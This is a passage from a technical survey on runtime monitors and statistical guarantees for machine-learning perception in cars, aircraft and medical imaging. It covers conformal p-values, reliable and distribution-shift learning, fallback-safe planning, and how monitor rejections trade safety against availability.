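The comparisons so far show how well each monitor did on particular sets of images. Researchers can also prove claims about untested inputs, but every such proof assumes something about where the inputs come from or how their correct labels arise. Developers can check some of these assumptions while a system runs, but must accept others unchecked.

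The simplest guarantee comes from an ordinary test set. If a model's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A model that makes no errors on the test therefore has an error rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single error in the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

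Developers can apply the same arithmetic to a safe region by counting only the inputs that the monitor accepts. If it accepts 2,850 of 3,000 test images and the model is right on all of them, the error rate among accepted inputs is below about 0.105%. Developers have to fix the monitor's threshold before the test, because otherwise they could pick one that happens to exclude every error in the sample.

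Independent test cases are hard to collect on the road. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent cases would. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 1% of 3,000 mammograms show implants, the test contains only 30 such images, and even a perfect result on them can't rule out an error rate as high as 10%.

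The bound applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. Suppose 1% of the inputs after release come from a condition the test left out, and the model gets all of them wrong. The overall error rate could then be 1.1%, eleven times the certified figure. More test cases from the original distribution would not reveal this.

### Where every consistent rule agrees

Reliable learning gives guarantees for new distributions by assuming something about the rule that determines the correct labels. A reliable learner either abstains or gives an answer that is certain to be right if the assumption holds. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied such learners in 1988, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later described the best possible one for training and test data from the same distribution. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory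 to inputs from a different distribution and to inputs that someone has tampered with.

The learner starts with a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a set of candidate rules that developers assume to include the true one. It keeps every rule that fits all the training data $S$. These rules form the version space, $\mathcal{H}_0(S)$. The learner answers only in the agreement region, where all of them give the same label:

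$$\text{Agree} = \{x : h_1(x) = h_2(x) \text{ for all } h_1, h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_0(S)\}$$

The true rule is one of those that remain, so any answer they all share must be correct. No reliable learner can answer on any other input, because where two remaining rules disagree, either could be the true one.

Suppose each input is a single number and is positive whenever it reaches some unknown threshold. The training data contain negatives up to 3 and positives from 5 upwards, so the threshold must lie between 3 and 5. Every threshold in that range makes 2 negative and 6 positive, and only the inputs between 3 and 5 remain undecided.

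The guarantee can hold for inputs far outside the range of the training data. An input of 1,000 is certain to be positive, even if the largest training example was 8. A distance-based monitor would probably do the opposite, rejecting 1,000 because it is far from the training examples and accepting 4 because it has training examples on both sides. Balcan and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even when the training and deployment distributions have no inputs in common, a case in which many earlier bounds are useless.

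The guarantee depends on the true rule belonging to the assumed class. Suppose the true rule makes an input positive only between 4 and 10. If all the positive training examples lie between 5 and 8, a simple threshold still fits them perfectly. The learner then wrongly guarantees that 1,000 is positive, and nothing in the training data reveals the mistake.

Widening the class of rules makes the assumption safer but shrinks the region. If developers allow intervals as well as thresholds, the learner still predicts "negative" up to 3 and "positive" from 5 to 8, but it abstains above 8. If they allow every possible rule, it abstains everywhere except at the training examples. Deep networks can fit almost any labelling, so their agreement region would be nearly as small and of little use. Balcan and colleagues list an efficient version for neural networks as an open problem.

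Developers could instead freeze a network and apply the method to its last layer, which is a linear rule on the feature vectors. They would be assuming that some linear rule on those features gives every correct label. Feature collapse can make that assumption false.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the learner will abstain after a shift. Balcan and colleagues bound this using a disagreement coefficient $\Theta$, which compares how much of the new distribution is in dispute with how closely the training data determine the rule. If the data determine the rule to within an error of $\varepsilon$, the learner answers on at least a share $1 - \Theta\varepsilon$ of new inputs, apart from a small allowance for an unlucky training sample. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10 with a true threshold of 4, the coefficient is 2. If the new inputs all fall between 3 and 5, it rises to 10.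 With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, guaranteed coverage falls from 99.8% to 99%. Coverage falls most when deployment brings more borderline cases, which need not look unusual.

Tampering calls for a further number, the reliability radius. An adversary may have altered an input before the learner receives it. The learner attaches a radius $\eta$ to its answer, which guarantees that the answer is right as long as the adversary moved the input by less than $\eta$. The size of the radius depends on what counts as right:

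- If the answer only has to be correct for the altered input, the radius is infinite throughout the agreement region. An input of 9 is positive no matter how it came to be 9.
- If the answer has to be correct for the original input, the radius in this example is the distance to the undecided gap. For 9 it is 4, because any original value above 5 was certainly positive. For 2 it is only 1.

This guarantee is stronger than certified robustness, which ensures only that small changes to an input leave a neural network's answer unchanged. A program that labels every image "no pedestrian" is robust in this sense, even though it is wrong whenever a pedestrian is present.

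Real data rarely fit any simple rule perfectly, so Balcan and colleagues keep every rule with a training error of at most $\nu$ and answer only where all of these rules agree. This widens the undecided gap. It also weakens the guarantee, because agreement among these rules ensures a correct answer only if the true rule is one of them.

### Testing unlabelled data from the new site

Reliable learning needs no data from the site where the system will be used, but developers who have unlabeled data from that site can estimate how often undecided cases occur there. In the threshold example, errors can occur only between 3 and 5. If none of 3,000 independent readings from a new site falls in that gap, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate there.

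Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made this kind of check into a general framework, TDS learning for short. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and unlabelled ones from a deployment distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. It then either rejects $\mathcal{D}'$ or accepts it and supplies a classifier. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

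- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on $\mathcal{D}'$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs in $\mathcal{D}'$ have the same distribution as those in $\mathcal{D}$, the learner accepts.

The framework is attractive because it assumes nothing about $\mathcal{D}'$. Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. But completeness applies only when there is no shift, so a learner may reject a new hospital's images even when its classifier would have worked well on them.

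The most general method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of $x_1$ or $x_1 x_2$. The learner rejects the new data if any moment up to a chosen degree $k$ differs too much from its value in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data therefore nearly agree on any data with matching moments. The argument extends to the true rule if low-degree polynomials can bound it closely from above and below.

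The number of moments grows quickly. With 512 features there are about 130,000 up to degree 2 and 2.9 billion up to degree 4.

The test and the guarantee apply to batches rather than single images, because the test compares an average over the batch with the training data, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is also an average. If a learner accepts a batch of 10,000 mammograms with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 100 of its answers may be wrong, and all of them could be for women with implants. The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the batch. A clinic could run such a test on a month of images before it starts using a model, and again after it replaces a scanner, but a car can't collect a batch of images from a snowstorm before it drives into one.

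The proofs cover only simple rules. The main example is the halfspace, which labels inputs by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Klivans and colleagues also treat intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and shallow logical formulas. The proofs also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but Sun and colleagues found that none of the classes had a Gaussian distribution in their network's features. For convex sets, any TDS learner provably needs time exponential in the number of features, while known methods of ordinary learning take time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

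Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) showed in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* that, even for a single halfspace, a broad family of efficient algorithms fails unless each label makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. If nearly every training example is negative, the data hardly show where the boundary lies, and a shift could move many inputs across it.

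Later work covers a somewhat wider range of rules. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient method for networks with one hidden layer and smooth (sigmoid) activations, if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their moments. Perception networks such as pedestrian detectors have dozens of layers, so the method does not cover them.

A car needs a decision about each input, which a related framework called PQ learning provides. A PQ learner produces a classifier and a selector, which acts as a monitor. The selector may reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training inputs, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. This guarantee limits both false alarms and undetected errors, which is close to what a safety engineer would ask for.

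In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that the two frameworks are equally hard if nothing is known about the training distribution. When a TDS learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between the training and deployment inputs. Their method turns that detection into a very weak test for single inputs, then strengthens the test by dividing the input space into regions. The selector rejects inputs in regions where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare.

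PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as a problem in learning logical formulas that researchers have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. The equivalence means that TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard too. Efficient guarantees therefore need assumptions about the training data, or a stronger way of collecting labels. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for halfspaces in which the learner can, before deployment, request the correct labels for inputs it chooses. For images, this would mean asking people to label artificial pictures, some of which may have no sensible label.

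Finally, unlabelled data can't reveal a change in how labels are assigned. If radiologists at a new hospital grade breast density more strictly, the images may be identical to the training images while the correct answers differ. The theory's measure of this is $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Every TDS guarantee for imperfect data includes a term that grows with $\lambda$, and estimating $\lambda$ generally requires labels from deployment.

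Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened the guarantee but could not remove this term. If the best rule in the class is wrong 2% of the time and the data distribution does not shift, the usual definition still allows the learner an error rate of 6%, plus $\varepsilon$. The new definition allows 4%, because it requires the classifier to disagree with each candidate rule on deployment data no more often than that rule errs in training.

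### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make no assumption about the true rule, and they work with any network and any score. They turn a strangeness score, such as a Mahalanobis distance, into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of a calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the method in detail. For a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ and $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the p-value is

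$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image. The p-value is then $20/1000 = 0.02$, so a monitor that rejects inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less would reject the new image.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The monitor rejects it only if its score is in the top 50, which happens exactly 5% of the time. The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself, so no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. A monitor with 99 calibration images therefore can't reject any image at a false-alarm rate set below 1%.

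The proof covers only inputs from inside the region, so it doesn't limit how many exits the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the image and drew its score at random would still satisfy the guarantee. It would reject 5% of familiar images and 5% of everything else, missing 95% of exits. A good score does better, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that, without assumptions about the outside cases or data from actual failures, nobody can guarantee that a monitor of robot behaviour detects failures.

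The same work argues that a low false-alarm rate makes a warning likely to be genuine, but this holds only if outside inputs are common enough. If 100 of 100,000 inputs come from outside and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches all of them, it also gives about 5,000 false warnings, so only about 2% of its warnings are genuine.

Bates and colleagues show that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among the images rejected from a batch. This would suit a clinic that wants to avoid wasting radiologists' time on ordinary scans. The procedure rejects fewer images when there is little evidence that any are unusual, and it still does not limit how many images from outside the region are missed.

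The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets developers might have drawn, but a real system has only one. With 999 images, the actual false-alarm rate usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% for roughly half of calibration sets. Developers who want more certainty can set a lower target. With 1,000 images, a target of 3.9% keeps the actual rate below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for every threshold at once.

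The p-values of different images are also slightly dependent when they are computed from the same calibration set, which matters if a clinic combines many of them to test whether a month of scans looks unusual. With three times as many new images as calibration images, Fisher's test, a widely used method for combining p-values, would raise a false alarm about 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

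Video causes a more serious problem, because successive frames resemble one another. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a monitor for a simulated emergency-braking system that combines the p-values from a short window of frames into one number, which grows when many of the p-values are small. This method assumes that the frames in a window are interchangeable apart from random noise. That is at best an approximation, because at the simulated speed of 90 kilometres per hour and 20 frames a second, the car moves 1.25 metres between frames. Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values may be neither independent nor evenly distributed. The monitor may still be useful, but the 5% figure is no longer proven.

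### Calibrating on failures

Developers can instead bound the rate of missed failures if they have examples of failure to calibrate on. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares it with states from 50 unsafe runs. A high p-value here means that the flight resembles past failures, and the monitor alerts the pilot when the p-value exceeds a chosen miss rate. In tests on 500 trajectories, the actual miss rate stayed below the chosen one.

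With 50 runs the smallest possible p-value is $1/51$, so a target below about 2% would make the monitor sound the alarm constantly. The guarantee also covers only failures drawn from the same source as those 50 runs. Test pilots know which limits they are approaching and can collect or simulate such runs. Makers of a pedestrian detector could also calibrate on known failures, but before the tests with reflective clothing, their collection might well have included no pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

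The errors that a guarantee covers also depend on what developers calibrate. Some conformal methods for object detection ensure that the box around an object is large enough, but only for objects that the network has found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a car could therefore have a valid 95% guarantee and still overlook pedestrians. To cover overlooked objects, developers can lower the detector's confidence threshold until the average share of real objects it misses in calibration, after a small correction for the size of the calibration set, is below the target. With 999 calibration images and a target of 5%, that average must be at most 4.9% before the correction. A lower threshold also produces more false detections, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

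Another option is to enlarge the boxes until they also cover the missed objects, but this fails on any image where the detector found nothing. In a study of railway signals, two of three pretrained detectors could not reach the target this way.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Researchers also use conformal methods to attach a set of possible answers to each input, so a density classifier might return "B or C" instead of a single grade. The method scores how badly each possible answer fits the input and leaves out those that fit worse than 95% of the correct answers in the calibration set. The resulting set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time. A large set indicates high uncertainty.

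This requires calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, an assumption that *KMM-CP* (2026) calls "rarely realistic in practice". Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to relax it when only the mix of inputs changes. They weight each calibration example by the likelihood ratio

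$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how often } x \text{ occurs in deployment}}{\text{how often } x \text{ occurs in calibration}}$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the idea with two groups, which in driving might be day and night. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images were taken by day and 100 at night, but the car will drive equally often in both. Each night image gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each daytime image a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The weighted calibration set then behaves like a smaller sample from the new mix, equivalent by a common rule of thumb to about 360 unweighted images.

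Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, the ordinary method covered the correct value 90.2% of the time. When they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, coverage dropped to 82.2%, and the weights brought it back to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment data, which is difficult for images.

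The method can't handle conditions missing from the calibration data. If the calibration source has no night images, the ratio for night requires dividing by zero, and there are no night scores to weight. When a condition is present but rare, the method appropriately returns larger sets of possible answers. If 1,000 calibration images have an average weight of 1, an input with a weight above about 53 gets a set containing every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

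Rare groups can also fare worse without the guarantee reflecting it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of the people on whom the system is used. The likelihood ratio for the group is about 21, and older bounds treat the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that this reduction depends instead on the average ratio among the 5% of deployment cases where it is highest, which is 5.2 here. A set of 10,000 cases then counts as about 1,900 cases instead of 480.

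That helps the overall guarantee but does little for the group, which has only about five of the 10,000 calibration cases. Because the group makes up just 1% of deployment, a valid 95% guarantee could hold even if the model were wrong about every member.

### Why no detector can recognise everything from outside

A guarantee that covers both false alarms and missed exits, whatever the outside inputs, would be much better, but no algorithm can provide one. Fang, Li and colleagues proved this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper. They showed that no learner that sees only inside data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of inside and outside distributions, however large its training set grows.

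If the same input can come from inside or outside the region, the best decision depends on how often each source produces it. Training data contain no information about the outside source, which is also why image likelihoods are not enough to make that decision.

Ruling out such overlap doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 training inputs are scattered between 0 and 3, the inside distribution may cover the whole range, or it may leave out narrow gaps between the observed values, and outside inputs may fall in those gaps. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well, and more data only make the gaps narrower.

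Fang and colleagues show that when inputs inside and outside the region do not overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect the outside ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 224 by 224 pixel grey images with 256 brightness levels has over 120,000 digits, so no training set will come close to covering them.

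Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and identified conditions under which learning is possible. The most useful condition is separation, which requires that no outside input come within a known distance $\tau$ of the inside distribution. The learner can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outside input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the region. This is a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k = 1$, so such a monitor can be trusted when separation holds and the training data cover the region well.

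The amount of data needed can be enormous, because the training examples must come within $\tau$ of nearly every point in the region. Dividing each of 512 feature axes in half produces about $10^{154}$ cells. Real features fill only a small part of that space, which presumably helps nearest-neighbour monitors work as well as they do.

Separation is also an assumption about inputs that developers have never seen. It may be reasonable for images that differ from the training data in both content and style, and Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the usual benchmarks have convenient properties like this. But separation fails for the dogs whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and developers could not have learned this from any amount of training data on cats.

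The table sets out what each guarantee covers and whether developers can check its assumptions once the system is in use.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | Can developers check this in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound from a clean test set ($3/n$) | Average error rate | Independent test cases from the same distribution as deployment | Partly: unlabelled data can reveal changes in the inputs, but not in the labels |
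| Reliable learning | Every answer that the learner gives, on any input | The true rule is in the hypothesis class | No, although a labelled error can disprove it |
| Testable learning with distribution shift | Average error rate on the source of a batch | A simple true rule, convenient training data, and later inputs like those in the batch | Partly: the test checks the batch, but not the rule |
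| Conformal p-value | False alarms on familiar inputs | New familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set | Partly: people can review a sample of inputs and count false alarms |
| Conformal calibration on failures | Missed failures | Future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones | Only afterwards, as new failures occur |
| Weighted conformal prediction | How often the set of answers includes the correct one | Unchanged labels, a known likelihood ratio, and no inputs absent from the calibration source | Partly: unlabelled data help to estimate the ratio, but checking the labels takes new labels |
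| Outside-input detection with separation | False alarms and missed exits, given enough data | Outside inputs stay at least a known distance away | No |

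## What should a system do outside its region, and what does refusing cost?

The guarantees described so far cover which inputs a monitor accepts or rejects, but not what happens to the car or the patient after a rejection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, points out that detection alone can't prevent harm, because the system also has to respond while it can still intervene. A rejection helps only if a safe action is still available, and even a safe action has drawbacks.

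### What a vehicle can do

When the perception system rejects an input, the car can alert its driver, slow down, stop, or switch to another sensor. Alerting the driver works only if the driver has time to look up, understand the scene and act. In some Tesla crashes, the alert came too late for that. Slowing down gives the driver and the software more time, and makes any collision less severe. Stopping is safe in a car park, but a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

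Emergency responses also tend to get less checking than normal driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that verifies each recovery manoeuvre before carrying it out. If none passes, the car brakes conservatively, but this braking doesn't have to pass the same test.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with a second perception path that has no learned components. When a monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data, the vehicle switches to this path and records the scene for retraining. The two paths are unlikely to share a software fault, but both could fail if they use the same camera and its lens is dirty. Hand-written programs are much worse than neural networks at tasks such as recognising pedestrians, so the second path can probably support only limited driving.

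A system can also try to correct a doubtful prediction instead of rejecting it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios. The car finished all of them safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with a learned perception model. The correction method uses data to estimate the set of true situations that could have led to the model's output, then works from that set. It made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe and caused no new failures. In the remaining 12, the true situation was sometimes missing from the estimated set, so the method's safety proof didn't apply.

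Even a timely warning may not be enough if the fallback is weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 failures that remained even with a monitor and a fallback controller in place. The fallback activated in all 30 but was insufficient, while late or missing detection contributed to only 9. Dense traffic often left the controller too little room to recover.

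### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). Its monitor takes half a second to detect a problem, and its brakes then slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 15 + 75 = 90 \text{ metres}$$

A monitor that reacts to thickening fog only when visibility has fallen to 60 metres reacts too late. If a stationary lorry appeared at that distance, the car would travel 15 metres before it began braking and would hit the lorry at about 19 metres per second. A test on labelled images would still count the monitor's rejection of the foggy image as a success.

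To stop within 60 metres, the car can be going no faster than 24 metres per second when the lorry appears. It therefore has to start slowing while visibility is still above 90 metres, when the perception model may still be working well. The threshold for slowing down should therefore be set some way inside the safe region.

Handing control to a person takes longer still. If a driver takes two seconds longer to respond than the automatic brakes, the stopping distance grows to 150 metres.

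Measures against false alarms also take time. Developers could require five rejections in a row before the car brakes, but at ten frames a second this would take most of the half-second in the example. Each further frame would add 3 metres to the stopping distance.

### Keeping an escape route open

A system can avoid reacting too late by never entering a situation that has no safe way out. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a planner that does this. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

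The method depends on a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without its learned perception. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to see obstacles. Formally, $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a recovery set if some policy $\pi_R$ keeps the vehicle inside it:

$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

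Here $x$ is the vehicle's state, $f$ gives its next state, and $w$ is a disturbance, such as wind, from a known range $\mathcal{W}$. The policy may use only $g(x)$, the measurements that remain accurate when the perception model fails, such as speed.

At each moment, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It takes the perception model's estimate of the vehicle's state and allows for errors up to a stated bound.
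2. It computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and permitted errors, using only the measurements that remain accurate.
3. The vehicle carries out the shared first action.
4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner starts again.

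Because the two plans share their first action, the car can still follow the fallback plan computed before the alarm after the alarm goes off. If the planner treated the unseen road as possibly blocked, it would never let the car in the fog drive at 30 metres per second with only 60 metres of visibility, because no fallback plan could stop the car in time.

The safety proof requires an alarm no later than the first perception error that exceeds the bound. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a conformal method, using recorded runs in which such an error occurred. They take only the first large error from each run, which avoids the problem that successive video frames resemble one another. With $N$ such errors and a target miss rate of $\delta$, the chance of missing the first large error is at most

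$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

For example, with 99 recorded errors and a target of 5%, the bound is 6%. It holds no matter how poor the monitor's strangeness score is, but a poor score would trigger the fallback far too often. The bound assumes that the vehicle meets the same mix of conditions as in the recorded runs. An extra term in the formula covers any difference, but developers can't put a useful limit on that term without further assumptions.

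The first tests used a simulated drone with an error-free monitor, so they tested only the planner. When the drone's vision failed during a landing, an ordinary planner crashed it, while the new one broke off the landing and flew it away. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The new planner slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the failure landed the drone on the road.

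Sinha and colleagues then tested the whole system on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The perception network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the test runs also included rain, snow and darkness. In an earlier demonstration without a fallback, all 20 aircraft ran off the runway after rain began. With the monitor calibrated on 100 runs and a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway in 900 test runs. Over 80% of the aircraft the system stopped would otherwise have failed.

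This result is much better than the 10% guarantee, but taxiing is an easy case because an aircraft that brakes to a halt on an empty runway is safe. A car on a motorway has no such simple recovery set. The method also can't return a vehicle to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the trip.

Engineers have to define the recovery set in advance, which some newer systems try to avoid. Hodge and colleagues describe two systems that use foundation models. FORTRESS uses them to generate fallback plans while a robot is moving, and AESOP uses them to choose among existing plans. FORTRESS treats a new fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure. This is a weaker standard than a recovery set, because a fallback can fail in a way that nobody has recorded.

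### Widening the safety margin

A system can also become more cautious as its perception becomes less certain, without waiting for an alarm. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) does this with a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive whenever the vehicle is in a safe state. A safety filter changes the driving commands as little as possible while keeping $h$ from falling below zero. Roughly, the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit gets stricter as $h$ approaches zero.

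The vehicle only has an estimate of its state, so an earlier version of the method added a fixed margin for perception errors. ATOM-CBF makes the margin grow with an uncertainty score $\mathrm{Unc}(y)$ for each sensor reading $y$:

$$\epsilon(y) = \lVert \varphi \cdot \mathrm{Unc}(y) \rVert_2$$

The factor $\varphi$ is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in a calibration set of familiar readings, excluding readings with outlying scores. If the factor for distance is 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, a reading with a score of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.2 metres, and a less familiar one with a score of 0.5 gets a margin of 1 metre.

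Yun and Azizan tested the method on a simulated small racing car that steers around an obstacle using laser scans. Its perception network was trained only on small round obstacles, but the test used large squares, triangles and stars. The uncertainty scores came from either an ensemble of networks or SCOD, a method that adds an uncertainty score to a single trained network. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

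| Outcome | Ordinary filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |

The ensemble separated unfamiliar scans from familiar ones better than SCOD did (AUROC 0.997 versus 0.956), yet it left the car stuck in two-thirds of the runs. The margin depends on the size of the scores, which AUROC doesn't measure because it uses only their ranking. The ensemble's scores rose so much on unfamiliar obstacles that the filter often found no acceptable way past.

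The car had no collisions in the experiments, but the mathematics guarantees safety only if the margin is at least as large as the actual error. With SCOD, the range allowed for distance errors included the true distance only about 21% of the time. The car may have avoided collisions partly because the unsafe zone was a circle drawn around each obstacle, which left spare room beside star-shaped and triangular obstacles.

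In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera had learned to locate a sphere in clear conditions but was tested with a cube in fog. When it used the ordinary filter, it collided in 97 of 100 trials, and it never collided when it used either version of ATOM-CBF. But the robot had no destination in this test, so the result doesn't show how often the extra caution would have stopped it from completing a task.

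### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejected everything would be perfectly safe in most published tests, so researchers also need to measure what it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this. Each is an average over the situations a system is likely to encounter:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
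- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with perfect perception.
- Availability cost is how much of its task the system fails to complete because of the monitor.

Safety gain can be negative under this definition, for example if the monitor makes a car brake hard for no reason and another car hits it from behind. Calculating the measures properly requires predicting everything that follows from each decision, so researchers usually simplify them.

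Dario and colleagues use a simple version for their runway detector. They count an image as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. For $n$ test images, the measures become

$$SG = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \qquad RH = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \qquad AC = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard then add up to the detector's error rate. This version treats every rejection of a wrong prediction as a full success and every needless rejection as having no effect on safety. Both assumptions are reasonable only if the aircraft has a good fallback.

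### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. It made an error on 20.2% of them. They then added their three monitors, which check the landing ranges, the image properties and the detector's output scores (the box monitor). The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the share of rejected images on which the detector had made an error.

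| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Landing ranges | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Landing ranges and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Landing ranges and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
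| Image properties and box monitor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard roughly in half, to 10.5%, but needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain of 9.7% is not far below the 12.7% sum of their separate gains.

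The improvement looks much smaller when compared with random rejection. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images and reduce the residual hazard to 10.5%. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced it to 12.0%. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accept. Only the box monitor is clearly better than chance at identifying errors, and it catches a fifth of them.

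Some of the lost availability is less serious than it appears. The test images include views from outside the permitted approach cone, which an aircraft on a normal approach would not produce. The landing check rejects them because the designers never promised that the detector would work there, but the measure counts a rejection as needless if the detector was right. The experiment also treats each image separately. During a real approach, the camera takes many pictures, and losing a few might not matter if the others pass the check.

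In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues tested the image-property check and the box monitor on damaged versions of the same images, at three levels of severity. Under medium Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to every pixel, the detector's error rate rose to 60.0%. The image-property check removed every error by rejecting every image, including the 40.0% that the detector had got right. The box monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong predictions, which left a residual hazard of 56.3%, and it also rejected 37% of the correct ones. It probably missed so many errors because, like SAFE, it has nothing to examine when the detector draws no box.

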